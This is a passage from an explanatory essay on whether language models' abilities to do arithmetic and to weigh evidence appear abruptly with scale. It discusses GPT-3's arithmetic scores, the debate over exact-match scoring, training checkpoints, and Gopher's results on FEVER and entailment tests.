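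The reversal supports the argument that judging evidence lowers loss. In the original theory, recognising entailment helps a model mainly by predicting what a writer will leave out. In real text, it also helps the model predict what the writer is likely to say next. Both patterns can occur, and the original one held for sentences joined by "and" or "or". For example, "I saw James" entails "I saw James or Olivia", but hardly anyone would write the second after the first.

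The models that predicted ordinary web text better also tended to do better on the reversed test, which is the relationship Steinhardt's rule needs. During the training of Pythia-12b, an openly documented model with 12 billion parameters, the score improved throughout and rose sharply on three of the collections after about a billion tokens. (How scores on fact-checking tests change with model size is a separate matter.)

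Word repetition could be a simpler explanation for these results. Entailed sentences often reuse words from the text before them, so a model that favours recently used words would give them higher probability without grasping what follows from what. The researchers checked that sentence length couldn't account for their results, and one of their smaller tests helps check for the effect of repetition. "Olivia saw Mia" entails "Mia was seen" but not "Olivia was seen". Both continuations reuse a name and otherwise need the same words, yet the reversed test still did better than chance on sentences like these. This suggests that the probabilities reflect who did what to whom, at least in simple cases.

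The survey of redundancy also gives a count of how often the ability would be useful, which is missing for arithmetic. If 36 percent of the entailed sentences in Wikipedia are summaries or conclusions, as in the whole sample, then one Wikipedia sentence in every 1,200 is of this kind. If a sentence has 25 tokens and recognising a conclusion in advance saves 0.61 nats, as in the detective novel, the average loss falls by about 0.00002 nats per token. That is less than a third of what perfect arithmetic saved under the assumptions used for the theatre's total. It must be an underestimate, because it leaves out evidence that makes a claim more likely without settling it, which is most evidence. But even a saving fifty times larger would be only 0.001 nats per token, which again suggests that models learn this ability late in training.

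### When writers get it wrong

The argument's weak point is that training text contains the conclusions people drew, which may not be the ones their evidence supported. If a judge convicts on flimsy testimony, the next word is "guilty", and a model that weighed the testimony correctly and predicted an acquittal has a higher loss than one that predicted the conviction.

Random mistakes in the text do little to reduce the value of judging evidence. Suppose a hundred judges each ignore the evidence in one case out of ten, at random, and return the wrong verdict. The best prediction in each case gives a probability of 0.9 to the verdict that the evidence supports. To make that prediction, the model has to identify that verdict, just as it has to work out the right total to predict a text with occasional mistakes in addition. Its most probable word will then be the right verdict every time, even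 though each judge is right only nine times in ten. This canceling of errors is one reason to think that a system trained to imitate people can do better than they do. In an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever rejected the claim that such a system can't outperform people, while granting that the claim looks true on the surface.

Bias is a more serious problem, because it doesn't cancel out. Suppose a columnist declares 90 percent of defendants guilty whatever the testimony, and the evidence in one case favours innocence by 4 to 1. A model that gives "guilty" a probability of 0.2, as the evidence warrants, has an expected loss of 1.47 nats on the columnist's verdict, compared with 0.33 for a model that gives it 0.9, so training on this columnist alone would teach a model to ignore evidence.

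The usual reply is that training text mixes many kinds of writer, and a model has to keep track of both the evidence and the writer to know when they will part. Suppose half the verdicts in a body of text come from the columnist's sort of writer, who now says "guilty" 95 percent of the time, and half from careful reporters who give the verdict that the evidence supports 95 percent of the time. The evidence points to guilt in half of all cases, equally often for both kinds of writer. The loss on the verdict then depends on what the model can judge:

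| What the model can judge | Expected loss on the verdict in nats |
|---|---|
| Neither the writer nor the evidence | 0.59 |
| The kind of writer only | 0.45 |
| The evidence only | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.20 |

Judging the evidence lowers the loss by 0.14 nats for a model that can't tell the writers apart and by 0.25 nats for one that can. Each ability makes the other more useful, so training still favors judging evidence when the corpus includes biased writers, as long as it also includes careful ones.

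The argument depends mostly on that condition, which will sometimes fail. If every writer on a subject repeats the same mistake, noticing it does not lower a model's loss. The reply also goes too far in claiming that a model must always track both. Evidence doesn't help predict a writer who always reaches the same verdict, but it does help predict a biased writer who still responds to evidence, such as a reviewer who needs twice as much proof before he will praise a rival's work.

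A model can also predict a conclusion in easier ways than weighing the evidence. A partisan writer usually leaves out testimony that doesn't suit him, so his verdict is predictable from which side he quotes, and often from his adjectives. Even careful writers often state the conclusion first. Newspapers put the verdict in the headline, and scientific papers put their main finding in the abstract. A model that reads the conclusion first can use it to predict the evidence that follows. This requires knowing which evidence goes with which conclusion, but not combining several clues to reach a conclusion, which is what a test of evidence-weighing is supposed to measure.

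A model that has learned to judge evidence well won't necessarily do so when someone asks it a question. A base model only continues text, as Sutskever reminded Huang, so if the prompt reads like the columnist's writing, the best continuation is the columnist's verdict. A base model's wrong answer may therefore mean that it couldn't judge the evidence, or that it did judge the evidence but predicted what a writer who hadn't would say. Whether today's assistants follow the evidence in front of them is a separate question.

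### Learning which sources to trust

Evidence usually reaches a reader through someone's report, and its strength depends on how reliable that person is. If a witness is right 80 percent of the time about which of two suspects she saw, her statement that it was suspect A multiplies the odds of A by four, but if she is right only half the time, it leaves the odds unchanged. A model that predicts the rest of the text well should therefore learn whose statements later text tends to confirm.

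Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested the related idea that a model absorbs more from a source that has been reliable in the past. They further trained a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia on made-up material about famous people, in which meaningless strings replaced the people's names. Some texts were definitions, such as "xyz" stands for Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two other meaningless strings, which represented two sources. Separate texts contained questions and answers, such as what xyz did, with the answer "Queen". The answers always agreed with the definitions from one source and contradicted those from the other.

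In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on new definitions from both sources, about people who had not appeared in the first stage, without any questions and answers to show which definitions were right. When they then questioned the model about these new people, its answers matched the definition more often if the definition came from the source that had been reliable before. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions with different random strings. It became noticeable at about one billion parameters and was greater in larger models.

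In the second stage, distinguishing between the sources did nothing to lower the loss. But the model had learned in the first stage that one source helped to predict other texts, and this still changed how it learned afterwards. Something similar could happen in pre-training, since the claims in a Wikipedia article are more useful for predicting other documents than those in an anonymous forum post. However, Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw the effect only in artificial data and had no conclusive explanation for it. One result didn't fit this pattern. When they asked the model directly for the name behind a string, it did better on definitions from a source it had never seen before than on those from the reliable one.

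The researchers also varied how reliable the sources were in the first stage. When each source was right half the time, the model ignored the source and relied on whether a definition agreed with the questions and answers. When the good source was right and the bad source wrong 95 percent of the time, the source mattered more than the agreement. The model absorbed false definitions from the good source more readily than true ones from the bad source, even though the training text included answers that showed which definitions were true. Trusting a source with a good record usually helps a model predict text, and the model can do this instead of checking what the source says.

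## Did arithmetic appear abruptly as models grew?

The best-known evidence that it did comes from GPT-3. In 2020 Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of the model, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and tested each on the same ten arithmetic tasks. Eight tasks involved adding or subtracting numbers with up to two, three, four or five digits. One involved multiplying numbers up to 99, and the last combined three single digits, as in 6+(4*8). Each task had 2,000 random problems, phrased as questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and the prompt showed 50 solved examples first. They scored by exact match, so an answer with one wrong digit counted as wrong.

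### GPT-3's scores at eight sizes

The percentages of right answers were as follows. Four-digit and five-digit subtraction, omitted here, closely tracked addition.

| Parameters | 2-digit + | 2-digit − | 3-digit + | 3-digit − | 4-digit + | 5-digit + | 2-digit × | Three single digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.00 | 1.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1.35 | 1.70 |
| 350 million | 4.10 | 1.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 2.90 | 2.15 |
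| 760 million | 3.50 | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | 2.70 | 3.90 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.50 | 2.70 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 2.85 | 5.75 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.90 | 7.35 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0 | 4.25 | 6.20 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 13.6 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 6.10 | 7.60 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 52.4 | 8.40 | 9.20 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 7.05 | 9.95 |
| 175 billion | 100 | 98.9 | 80.4 | 94.2 | 25.5 | 9.30 | 29.2 | 21.3 |

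The 13-billion-parameter model solved about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions and less than 10 percent of everything else. The largest model solved every two-digit addition, about 80 percent of three-digit additions and 94 percent of three-digit subtractions. (For three-digit addition, the paper's main text gives 80.2 percent and its full table gives 80.4.) Six of the eight models scored about 1 percent or less on three-digit problems, and there was no sign in those scores that the largest model would do so well.

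The smallest models probably weren't adding at all. The numbers in the two-digit problems ranged from 0 to 99, so a model that always copied the larger number would be right whenever the other was 0. That happens 2.0 percent of the time, which is exactly the smallest model's score. In multiplication, always answering 0 would also be right 2.0 percent of the time. No trick this simple explains 8.9 or 11.9 percent on two-digit addition, so the models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters must have learned something more, though their scores were still too low for anyone to say that they could add.

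One possible explanation for the jump is that only the largest model was big enough to memorise the answers. To check, Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for their three-digit problems, and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. If those samples are representative, the training data contained, in the forms they searched for, about 8,500 of the million possible three-digit additions and only about 1,000 of the subtractions. Yet the largest model was better at subtraction, which is the opposite of what memorising would produce. A likelier reason for its better subtraction is that the answers never have more than three digits, while half of the sums have four. The model also often failed to carry a 1, which is an error in calculation rather than recall.

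The search would have missed sums written in a column or as word problems. It also covered only three-digit problems. A large model could have memorised the two-digit sums, so its perfect score on those is weaker evidence of calculation than its 80 percent on three-digit ones.

The size of the jump also depends on the prompt. Between the two largest models, the score on three-digit addition rises from 8 to 80 percent with 50 solved examples, from 15.4 to 65.5 percent with one, and from 1.4 to 34.2 percent with an instruction and no examples. The smaller of the two, with 13 billion parameters, did better on three-digit addition with one example than with 50, while the largest model did worse. The smaller model also did better on two-digit addition with one example, scoring 73.0 percent. These scores measure how well a model uses a prompt as well as how well it adds, and the two may not improve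 at the same pace.

In 2022, Wei and colleagues made arithmetic one of their leading examples of emergence. They used a BIG-Bench test that mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, and plotted scores against training computation. GPT-3's scores stayed close to zero until about $2 \times 10^{22}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), at 13 billion parameters. Scores for LaMDA, a Google model built for conversation, stayed close to zero until about $10^{23}$ operations, at 68 billion parameters. The same pattern in a second family of models makes it unlikely that the jump was an accident of GPT-3's training. But LaMDA needed about five times as much computation, so a forecast based on GPT-3's curve would have placed LaMDA's jump too early.

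Wei and colleagues say three-digit addition and subtraction emerged with the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, which got 8 or 9 percent of those problems right. Brown and colleagues emphasized the improvement from that model to the next larger one. Both readings of the same numbers are reasonable, since Wei and colleagues looked for the point where a score rises above chance, and Brown and colleagues for the point where it becomes good.

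### What the wrong answers looked like

Exact match scores a number close to the right answer the same as a meaningless one. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) instead plotted the probabilities that GPT-3 models of different sizes gave to various numbers as the next token. The prompt was the question "What is 6 times 4?" followed by the beginning of a reply, "6 times 4 is".

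The smallest models gave some probability to small numbers near 6 and 4. Somewhat larger ones favoured multiples of 4 and of 6, as if they could identify the question as multiplication but not work out the answer. The largest confidently chose 24. The loss on 24 fell smoothly as models grew, although Henighan and colleagues also described what they saw as "phases of learning".

A rough calculation shows how much a model can improve while its score stays near zero. A model that gives equal probability to every number from 1 to 60 has a loss of 4.1 nats on the answer 24. Twenty of those numbers are multiples of 4 or 6, and a model that divides its probability equally among them has a loss of 3.0 nats. The second model has ruled out two-thirds of the candidates, but both models will almost always answer wrongly. Narrowing the candidates in the same way lowers the loss on a three-digit total.

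Similar stages appeared when Henighan and colleagues asked for the first and the second president of the United States. Tiny models gave the right names almost no probability. Larger ones answered George Washington to both questions, and only even larger models told the two questions apart. The stages may therefore have as much to do with understanding questions as with multiplying. Six times four is also just one problem, and it appears in every multiplication table, so the largest models could have remembered the answer. The plot shows that a model's answers can improve steadily while its score stays flat, but not that this happened with three-digit addition.

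### The objection to exact match

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came largely from the way researchers scored the tests. They start from the smooth fall of the loss. Suppose that the loss per token on the answers to sums falls as a power law in the number of parameters $N$, with a constant $c$ and a negative exponent $\alpha$. A loss is minus the logarithm of a probability, so the probability $p$ that a model gets one token right is

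$$p(N)=\exp\!\big(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\big)$$

This rises smoothly towards 1 as models grow. If the answer has $L$ tokens and errors on different tokens are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is $p^L$. The expected number of wrong tokens is $L(1-p)$. For an answer of five tokens:

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token in nats | Share of answers wholly right | Wrong tokens per answer |
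|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 77% | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 95% | 0.05 |

The exact-match score understates progress most in weak models. If a larger model raises the chance of getting each token right from 20 to 40 percent, its share of fully correct answers rises only from 0.03 to 1 percent, and both look like zero on a graph. A smaller gain per token, from 80 to 95 percent, raises the score by 44 points. Counting wrong tokens instead shows each gain in proportion to its size.

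A small set of test problems makes the flat part look even flatter. A model with a 20 percent chance of getting each token right would solve, on average, 0.6 problems out of 2,000 five-token problems, so it would probably score zero or one. GPT-3's scores of zero on five-digit addition are therefore compatible with some ability to get individual digits right.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on the GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered through its API in March 2023. They had the models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. They generated answers both by always taking the most probable token and by sampling tokens according to their probabilities. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match scores showed the familiar sharp rise. When they scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change,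 add or remove to correct an answer, the curve became smooth. With many more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. Exact-match scores also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula $p^L$ predicts.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that abrupt jumps also depended on the scoring rule in tasks other than arithmetic. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench appeared under just two rules, exact match and a multiple-choice score that counts only the top-ranked option. They also produced jumps deliberately, using image-recognition networks that improved gradually with size. When they gave credit only if a network classified several images in a row correctly, scores rose sharply with size.

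### Does smoother scoring remove the jump?

People usually defend exact match by arguing that a sum is useful only if every digit is right. A shop that prints £932 on a bill for £632 has two of the three digits right but overcharges the customer by £300. On this view, the climb from 8 to 80 percent is what matters, because it separates a model nobody would trust with a three-digit sum from one that somebody might. This is a good reason to report exact-match scores, but it doesn't show that the ability developed abruptly, since a useful threshold can lie anywhere on a smooth curve.

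Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2022 that scoring long answers by exact match might make gradual improvement look like emergence. They thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, because similar jumps occurred on multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing. If the probability of the right option rises from 0.49 to 0.51 on a two-way choice, the score goes from zero to full marks. LaMDA's jumps disappeared when they rescored its answers with the Brier score, which for a two-way choice is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right option.

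The GPT-3 scores allow a check on how much of the arithmetic jump exact match accounts for. Three-digit subtraction is the most convenient task, because the answers have at most three digits. If the errors on separate digits are independent, the cube root of the exact-match score estimates the chance of getting one digit right:

| Parameters | Wholly right | Implied chance per digit | Implied loss per digit in nats |
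|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.05% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 350 million | 0.10% | 10% | 2.3 |
| 760 million | 0.15% | 11% | 2.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.35% | 15% | 1.9 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.65% | 19% | 1.7 |
| 6.7 billion | 1.05% | 22% | 1.5 |
| 13 billion | 9.20% | 45% | 0.8 |
| 175 billion | 94.2% | 98% | 0.02 |

Part of the objection holds up well here, because the six smallest models were improving with size even though they looked equally bad on exact match. Their implied chance of getting each digit right rose steadily from about the level of blind guessing to more than twice that.

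Nevertheless, the steep part remains. The chance of getting a digit right rises from 8 to 22 percent as models become 54 times larger, then doubles to 45 percent when the size doubles. Between the smallest model and the sixth, which has 6.7 billion parameters, the implied loss per digit falls as a power law with an exponent of about 0.13. If that curve had continued, the largest model would have got about 37 percent of digits and 5 percent of whole answers right, but it got 94 percent of whole answers right. From the sixth model on, the exponent is about 1.3.

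These figures are rough. The smallest model got only one of 2,000 answers right, although starting the curve at the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which got seven right, gives the same forecast of 5 percent. GPT-3's tokens are also not single digits, and how a model splits numbers into tokens affects how it calculates. Errors on separate digits are not independent, since one missed carry can spoil two of them, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. The cube root corrects for needing all the digits at once, but not for the threshold created by scoring only the model's final answer. A correct digit that the model always ranked a close second would get no credit until it ranked first.

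Schaeffer and colleagues assume only that the loss falls smoothly, which allows it to bend away from a single power law. They say that language models may have some genuinely emergent abilities, and they cite work by Caballero and colleagues that explains jumps by a break in the power law. A break near 6.7 billion parameters would fit GPT-3's subtraction scores well. In that case, the abrupt rise would be partly an effect of exact-match scoring and partly a real change in how fast the models improved as they grew.

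Another of GPT-3's tests suggests that exact match alone isn't enough to produce a jump. Brown and colleagues had the models restore English words whose letters had been rotated, so that "lyinevitab" should become "inevitably". Again, only fully correct answers counted. From smallest to largest, the eight models scored 4.6, 9.3, 10.7, 14.5, 16.7, 21.9, 27.7 and 37.9 percent, with no sudden rise. The comparison isn't perfect, because GPT-3 reads most words as only one or two tokens, so exact match multiplies few per-token probabilities together. But three-digit answers are also short, and their scores followed a very different pattern.

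Edit distance also has weaknesses as a measure of arithmetic. If the correct answer is 8,632, then 8,631 and 1,632 score the same because each has one wrong digit, though the first is off by 1 and the second by 7,000. A model that has learned only to answer with a four-digit number will score better than one that writes a sentence, and will match some digits by luck. Some of the smooth improvement could therefore come from learning the format and the easier first and last digits, while the ability to carry through the middle of the sum developed later and faster.

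### The gap between 13 and 175 billion

The GPT-3 data would leave much of the question open even without any dispute about scoring, because the model sizes are unevenly spaced. Up to 13 billion parameters, each model is at most 2.8 times as large as the one before it. The last model is 13.5 times as large as its predecessor, a gap that takes up more than a third of the range on the logarithmic scale researchers use for such graphs. Accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8 to 80 percent across that gap, but the data don't show where the rise occurred. They are consistent with a 20-billion-parameter model scoring 75 percent, or with a 100-billion-parameter model still scoring only 20 percent.

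The best evidence for an abrupt rise is therefore two-digit addition, where scores rose most steeply between two models of similar size. From 6.7 to 13 billion parameters, less than a tenth of the range, the score rose by 44 points with 50 examples in the prompt and by 53 points with one. Taking the square root of the score to estimate accuracy per digit in a two-digit answer still gives a rise from about 34 to 75 percent. No other step between neighbouring models shows a rise nearly as large, except the last, which covers a much larger increase in size.

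Schaeffer and colleagues had even fewer model sizes, because OpenAI offered only four, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. These did not include the 13-billion-parameter model, where accuracy on two-digit addition rose sharply. A curve through four points, with the last model 26 times as large as the one before, will look smooth for many different patterns of improvement between those sizes. Some of the available models had also been trained further to follow instructions, so they differed in more than size.

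Not every family of models repeats the pattern. DeepMind's researchers compared Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, with smaller models of the same design that had up to 7.1 billion. They found large gains from scale in reading comprehension and fact-checking, but much smaller gains in mathematical and logical reasoning. Gopher was larger than GPT-3, so size alone evidently doesn't guarantee a leap in everything that involves numbers. The finding doesn't directly contradict GPT-3's arithmetic scores, because many of Gopher's mathematical tests were multiple-choice exam questions, and a model that adds correctly can still fail at algebra.

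Arithmetic improves more evenly with size when the training text consists of it. Henighan and colleagues also trained models from scratch on nothing but computer-generated mathematics problems, and measured the loss on problems harder than those in training. For a model with $N$ parameters they fitted

$$L(N)=0.28+\left(\frac{N}{11{,}000}\right)^{-0.16}$$

in nats per token. Making a model a hundred times larger cuts the second term roughly in half, with no sudden drop at any size. The loss on most individual types of problem followed approximate power laws too, at least for problems of the same kind as in training, some of which the models may have seen before. A smooth loss can still produce a jump in whole answers, as Schaeffer and colleagues' formula shows, so this doesn't prove that exact-match scores would have risen smoothly. It does suggest that the long flat stretch in GPT-3's scores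 owes something to how rare sums are in ordinary text.

### Following arithmetic through training

Comparing finished models of different sizes will always leave gaps between the sizes tested, because each model is expensive to train. A cheaper way to see whether an ability appears suddenly is to save copies of one model's weights, called checkpoints, at many points during training and test each copy. Researchers can then plot the results against the amount of text the model has trained on instead of its size, with the points as close together as necessary.

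*LLM360 K2* (2025) describes this kind of tracking for an openly documented model with 65 billion parameters. Its developers divided 120 checkpoints into six groups of 20, in order of training, and calculated how often the model answered individual test questions correctly in each group. The model did poorly at every stage on most of the questions they selected for this analysis. On some, it improved only in the fifth group. It also answered some questions correctly for a time but lost the ability before training ended. A score from the last checkpoint alone can therefore mislead on any subject, and each of GPT-3's eight scores comes from one finished model.

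Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity at each checkpoint, which avoids the argument about exact match because it doesn't depend on the model's answers. They train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information from that activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains that information, though the model may not use it.

*Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* applies this method to its model trained on text that teaches arithmetic. The researchers probed layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 for the correct next digit of an answer and measured how strongly the network favoured that digit over its competitors. Early in training, the model mainly learned patterns of language, such as grammar and which words belong together, and arithmetic developed on top of that. We would expect this order if models learn common patterns first. Because the text was designed to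 teach arithmetic, a shortage of examples isn't the only reason for the delay.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) provides the clearest contrast between gradual and sudden learning. It examined how networks represent numbers internally, particularly through patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. A pattern that repeats every 10 encodes a number's last digit, which the network needs to work out the last digit of a sum. In models pre-trained on ordinary language, these patterns strengthened smoothly from the start of training, with no sudden transition, and so did a probe's success at reading them. The paper attributes this to the variety of contexts in which a language model encounters numbers, which prevents it from memorising a fixed set of examples.

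A language model's ability to add seems to be connected to how well it represents numbers, though the two are distinct. In one comparison in *Convergent Evolution*, only one model had developed number representations that a probe could separate cleanly, and it then learned arithmetic faster than the others. A model may therefore gradually develop what it needs for addition long before it can add. This would explain why GPT-3's middle-sized models did better than any simple trick would, but still got most sums wrong.

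Models that the same researchers trained on addition alone did show sudden learning, but not where the argument about exact match would predict it. On nine-digit addition, accuracy rose smoothly to nearly 100 percent on both training problems and new ones. On three-digit addition, where the answer was a single token, one model first got all its training problems right while failing on new ones. Its accuracy on new problems then jumped after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens of training. Researchers call this delayed leap from memorising to generalising "grokking".

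The nine-digit sums did not look more abrupt than the three-digit ones, as they should have if the need to get many tokens right were the main cause of jumps. A more likely explanation is that a model can memorize a large share of the million possible three-digit additions, so training puts little pressure on it to learn a general procedure, but it could not memorize the $10^{18}$ possible nine-digit ones. Training on longer answers also rewards the model separately for each part it gets right.

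Even the three-digit jump was not reliable. The researchers repeated the experiment with the same model size, task and training method but a different random seed, the number that determines details such as the network's starting weights. The model never mastered its training problems, and its accuracy on new ones stayed at chance level. These networks were trained only on sums, and chance may matter less when models train on ordinary text. But Brown and colleagues compared only one GPT-3 model at each size, so some of the difference between neighbouring scores could be due to chance in training rather than size.

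## Did judging evidence appear abruptly as models grew?

Steinhardt argues that it did, based on one graph of scores on the fact-checking test FEVER. He saw a phase transition in how Gopher and its smaller relatives used side information. The DeepMind researchers who published the graph described it without mentioning any jump. Tests of entailment offer more evidence, but their scores are harder to interpret than scores on sums, because a model has to work out what an unusual question is asking, and often which letter stands for which answer, before its judgement can affect its score.

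### The FEVER test

For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write short claims based on sentences from Wikipedia and then alter them, for example by negating them, swapping one person for another or making them more specific. This produced 185,445 claims. Annotators who didn't know the original sentence then labelled each claim supported, refuted or not enough information. For the first two labels, they also had to pick out the sentences that justified the label. For example, evidence dating Damon Albarn's first solo album to 2014 refutes the claim that his debut album came out in 2011.

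Under the guidelines, annotators judged whether the chosen sentences, on their own, gave strong reason to believe or disbelieve the claim. Thorne and colleagues wanted them to apply this test strictly. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer doesn't refute the claim that she is Canadian, because she could hold both citizenships. The right label is therefore "not enough information."

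FEVER tests a simple kind of evidence-weighing. The claims average about nine words, and only one in six requires combining evidence from several sentences. The labels don't record how strong the evidence is, and no claim poses a problem like the one in the detective novel, where three villagers' statements amount to a single clue.

### Gopher with and without the evidence

Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, trained six models on the same mixture of text for the same number of tokens. The smallest had 44 million parameters, and the largest, Gopher, had 280 billion. For FEVER, they gave each model a prompt with 15 labelled claims, five for each label, followed by a new claim. They ran the test once with only the claims and once with the evidence for each claim included.

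They didn't simply take the label that the model ranked first. They recorded the probabilities it gave to the three labels and fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to turn these into a verdict. If $q$ is the list of three probabilities, the classifier gives label $k$ the probability

$$P(k\mid q)=\frac{\exp(w_k\cdot q+b_k)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j\cdot q+b_j)}$$

where $w$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to labelled examples. Suppose a small model gives "supported" a probability of 0.9 when the evidence supports the claim and 0.8 when it doesn't. Its first choice is always "supported", which earns no more than guessing, but the regression can learn that 0.8 is a bad sign. This method picks up weak signals that a cruder score would miss, so a jump in its results would be harder to blame on all-or-nothing scoring than the jump in GPT-3's sums.

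Without evidence, accuracy rose steadily with model size and reached 50 percent for Gopher, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Rae and colleagues report that every model beat the baseline when given evidence. Models with more than a billion parameters roughly matched the 88 percent scored by a system that Thorne and colleagues had trained specifically on FEVER. Accuracy improved only a little between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, but enough to put Gopher slightly ahead of the best specially trained system.

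This account doesn't rule out Steinhardt's. If the smallest models scored much lower, accuracy may have risen steeply below 1.4 billion parameters. But it changed little between 1.4 billion and 280 billion, which is three-fifths of the family's size range on a logarithmic scale. On addition, by contrast, most GPT-3 models scored near zero, and nearly all the improvement came in the two largest models.

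Steinhardt was also right that the models used the evidence, since adding it raised Gopher's score by nearly 40 points, but it is less clear what they used it for.

### Scoring well without weighing the evidence

Claims labelled "not enough information" come with no evidence, so Rae and colleagues paired them with random sentences from Wikipedia. One such claim, that the actor John DiMaggio had a role on *Justice League*, might well be paired with a sentence about a Norwegian railway station. The model can get the right label by detecting that the claim and the sentence are unrelated.

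If the three labels are equally common, a model that always notices this and guesses between supported and refuted will score

$$\frac{1}{3}+\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{2}\approx 67\%$$

A large model can also use what it remembers. When shown only the claims, Gopher could tell supported claims from refuted ones 78 percent of the time, presumably because its training text included Wikipedia. Replacing the one half in the formula with 0.78 gives 85 percent, so a model with Gopher's memory could come within three points of the specially trained system without comparing any claim with its evidence.

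This is the most such a strategy could achieve, because it assumes the model detects every mismatch. The strategy is also less useful to smaller models, which store fewer facts. A 1.4-billion-parameter model that gets close to 88 percent is probably using the evidence, even if only by checking whether a name or date in the claim also appears there.

Thorne and colleagues had measured how much the random sentences help. For claims without evidence, they filled in either a random sentence or a sentence from the Wikipedia page that best matched the claim. They trained two systems on each kind of filler. One was a small network whose input was little more than word frequencies and the overlap between claim and evidence, and the other was the stronger system whose score of 88 percent Rae and colleagues used for comparison.

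| System | Random sentence | Sentence from the closest page |
|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency network | 73.81% | 65.13% |
| Stronger trained system | 88.00% | 80.82% |

The word-frequency network has hardly any means of understanding a sentence, yet it scored almost 74 percent on the easier version. The 88 percent figure also comes from that version, and the same system scored seven points lower when the irrelevant sentences were at least about the right subject. Because it had been trained on random sentences, it also tended to treat related but uninformative sentences as support or refutation when Thorne and colleagues ran it on sentences found by a search program. Gopher's prompt contained the same kind of random sentences, so it may have encouraged the same error.

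A second test in the Gopher paper, MultiFC, avoids this problem. It contains real claims from fact-checking websites, such as one that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, with snippets from web pages as evidence. Rae and colleagues reduced the websites' 165 verdicts to two labels, supported and refuted, so a model gains nothing by spotting irrelevant text. Gopher's macro-F1 score, which gives the two labels equal weight however common each is, was 64 percent on the claims alone and 67 percent with the evidence. This three-point gain is far smaller than the one on FEVER. Some of the snippets may have been too poor to help even a careful human reader much, but the result gives no sign that Gopher had acquired a general ability to judge claims by the evidence.

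BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests that Wei and colleagues also used, includes several on what follows from a given text. Rae and colleagues ran them with five solved examples in the prompt. In the table, Entailed Polarity covers inferences that depend on a verb, such as whether someone who forgot to lock a door locked it. Analytic Entailment covers inferences that depend on word meanings more generally, and Presuppositions covers what a sentence takes for granted. In Formal Fallacies, the model must judge whether an argument is valid.

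| Test | Guessing | 44 million | 117 million | 417 million | 1.4 billion | 7.1 billion | 280 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed Polarity | 50 | 55.9 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 65.7 | 74.8 | 89.5 |
| Analytic Entailment | 50 | 57.6 | 40.9 | 42.4 | 47.0 | 43.9 | 53.0 |
| Presuppositions | 33 | 31.1 | 35.8 | 39.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 | 34.0 |
| Formal Fallacies | 50 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 50.3 | 51.6 | 51.1 | 50.7 |

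On Entailed Polarity, the models improved fairly gradually, and even the second smallest did clearly better than chance. On the other three tests, Gopher itself was still at or near chance. Some of these tests are small (the Analytic Entailment scores are all consistent with just 66 questions), so differences of a few points aren't meaningful. But the models with more than a billion parameters should have done better than this if they had learned to judge in general what follows from a text, so FEVER seems to have measured something narrower.

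### GPT-3 on entailment

The strongest evidence that this ability appears abruptly, and only in large models, comes from GPT-3. OpenAI's researchers tested all eight sizes of the model on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Only the largest did convincingly better than guessing. It scored 69.0 percent with 32 solved examples in the prompt, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. BERT-Large, a much smaller and older model trained on the task, scored 71.7 percent.

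"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also tested GPT-3 on ANLI, where a model must decide whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Annotators wrote the questions to fool existing models, and the test contains only questions that did, so shortcuts that work on other tests tend to fail. All seven smaller versions of GPT-3 scored about 33 percent, the level of guessing. On the third and hardest set of questions, the largest version closed almost half of the gap between guessing and the best system trained for the task.

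These curves look like the ones for three-digit addition, with a long flat stretch followed by a rise in the largest model, but the rise is much smaller. Three-digit addition went from 8 to 80 percent between the two largest models. Here the largest model scored only 69 percent on yes-or-no questions and even lower on ANLI, so the ability was starting to appear but had not climbed from chance to good performance. As with addition, the last two models differ so much in size that the curves don't show how suddenly the rise began.

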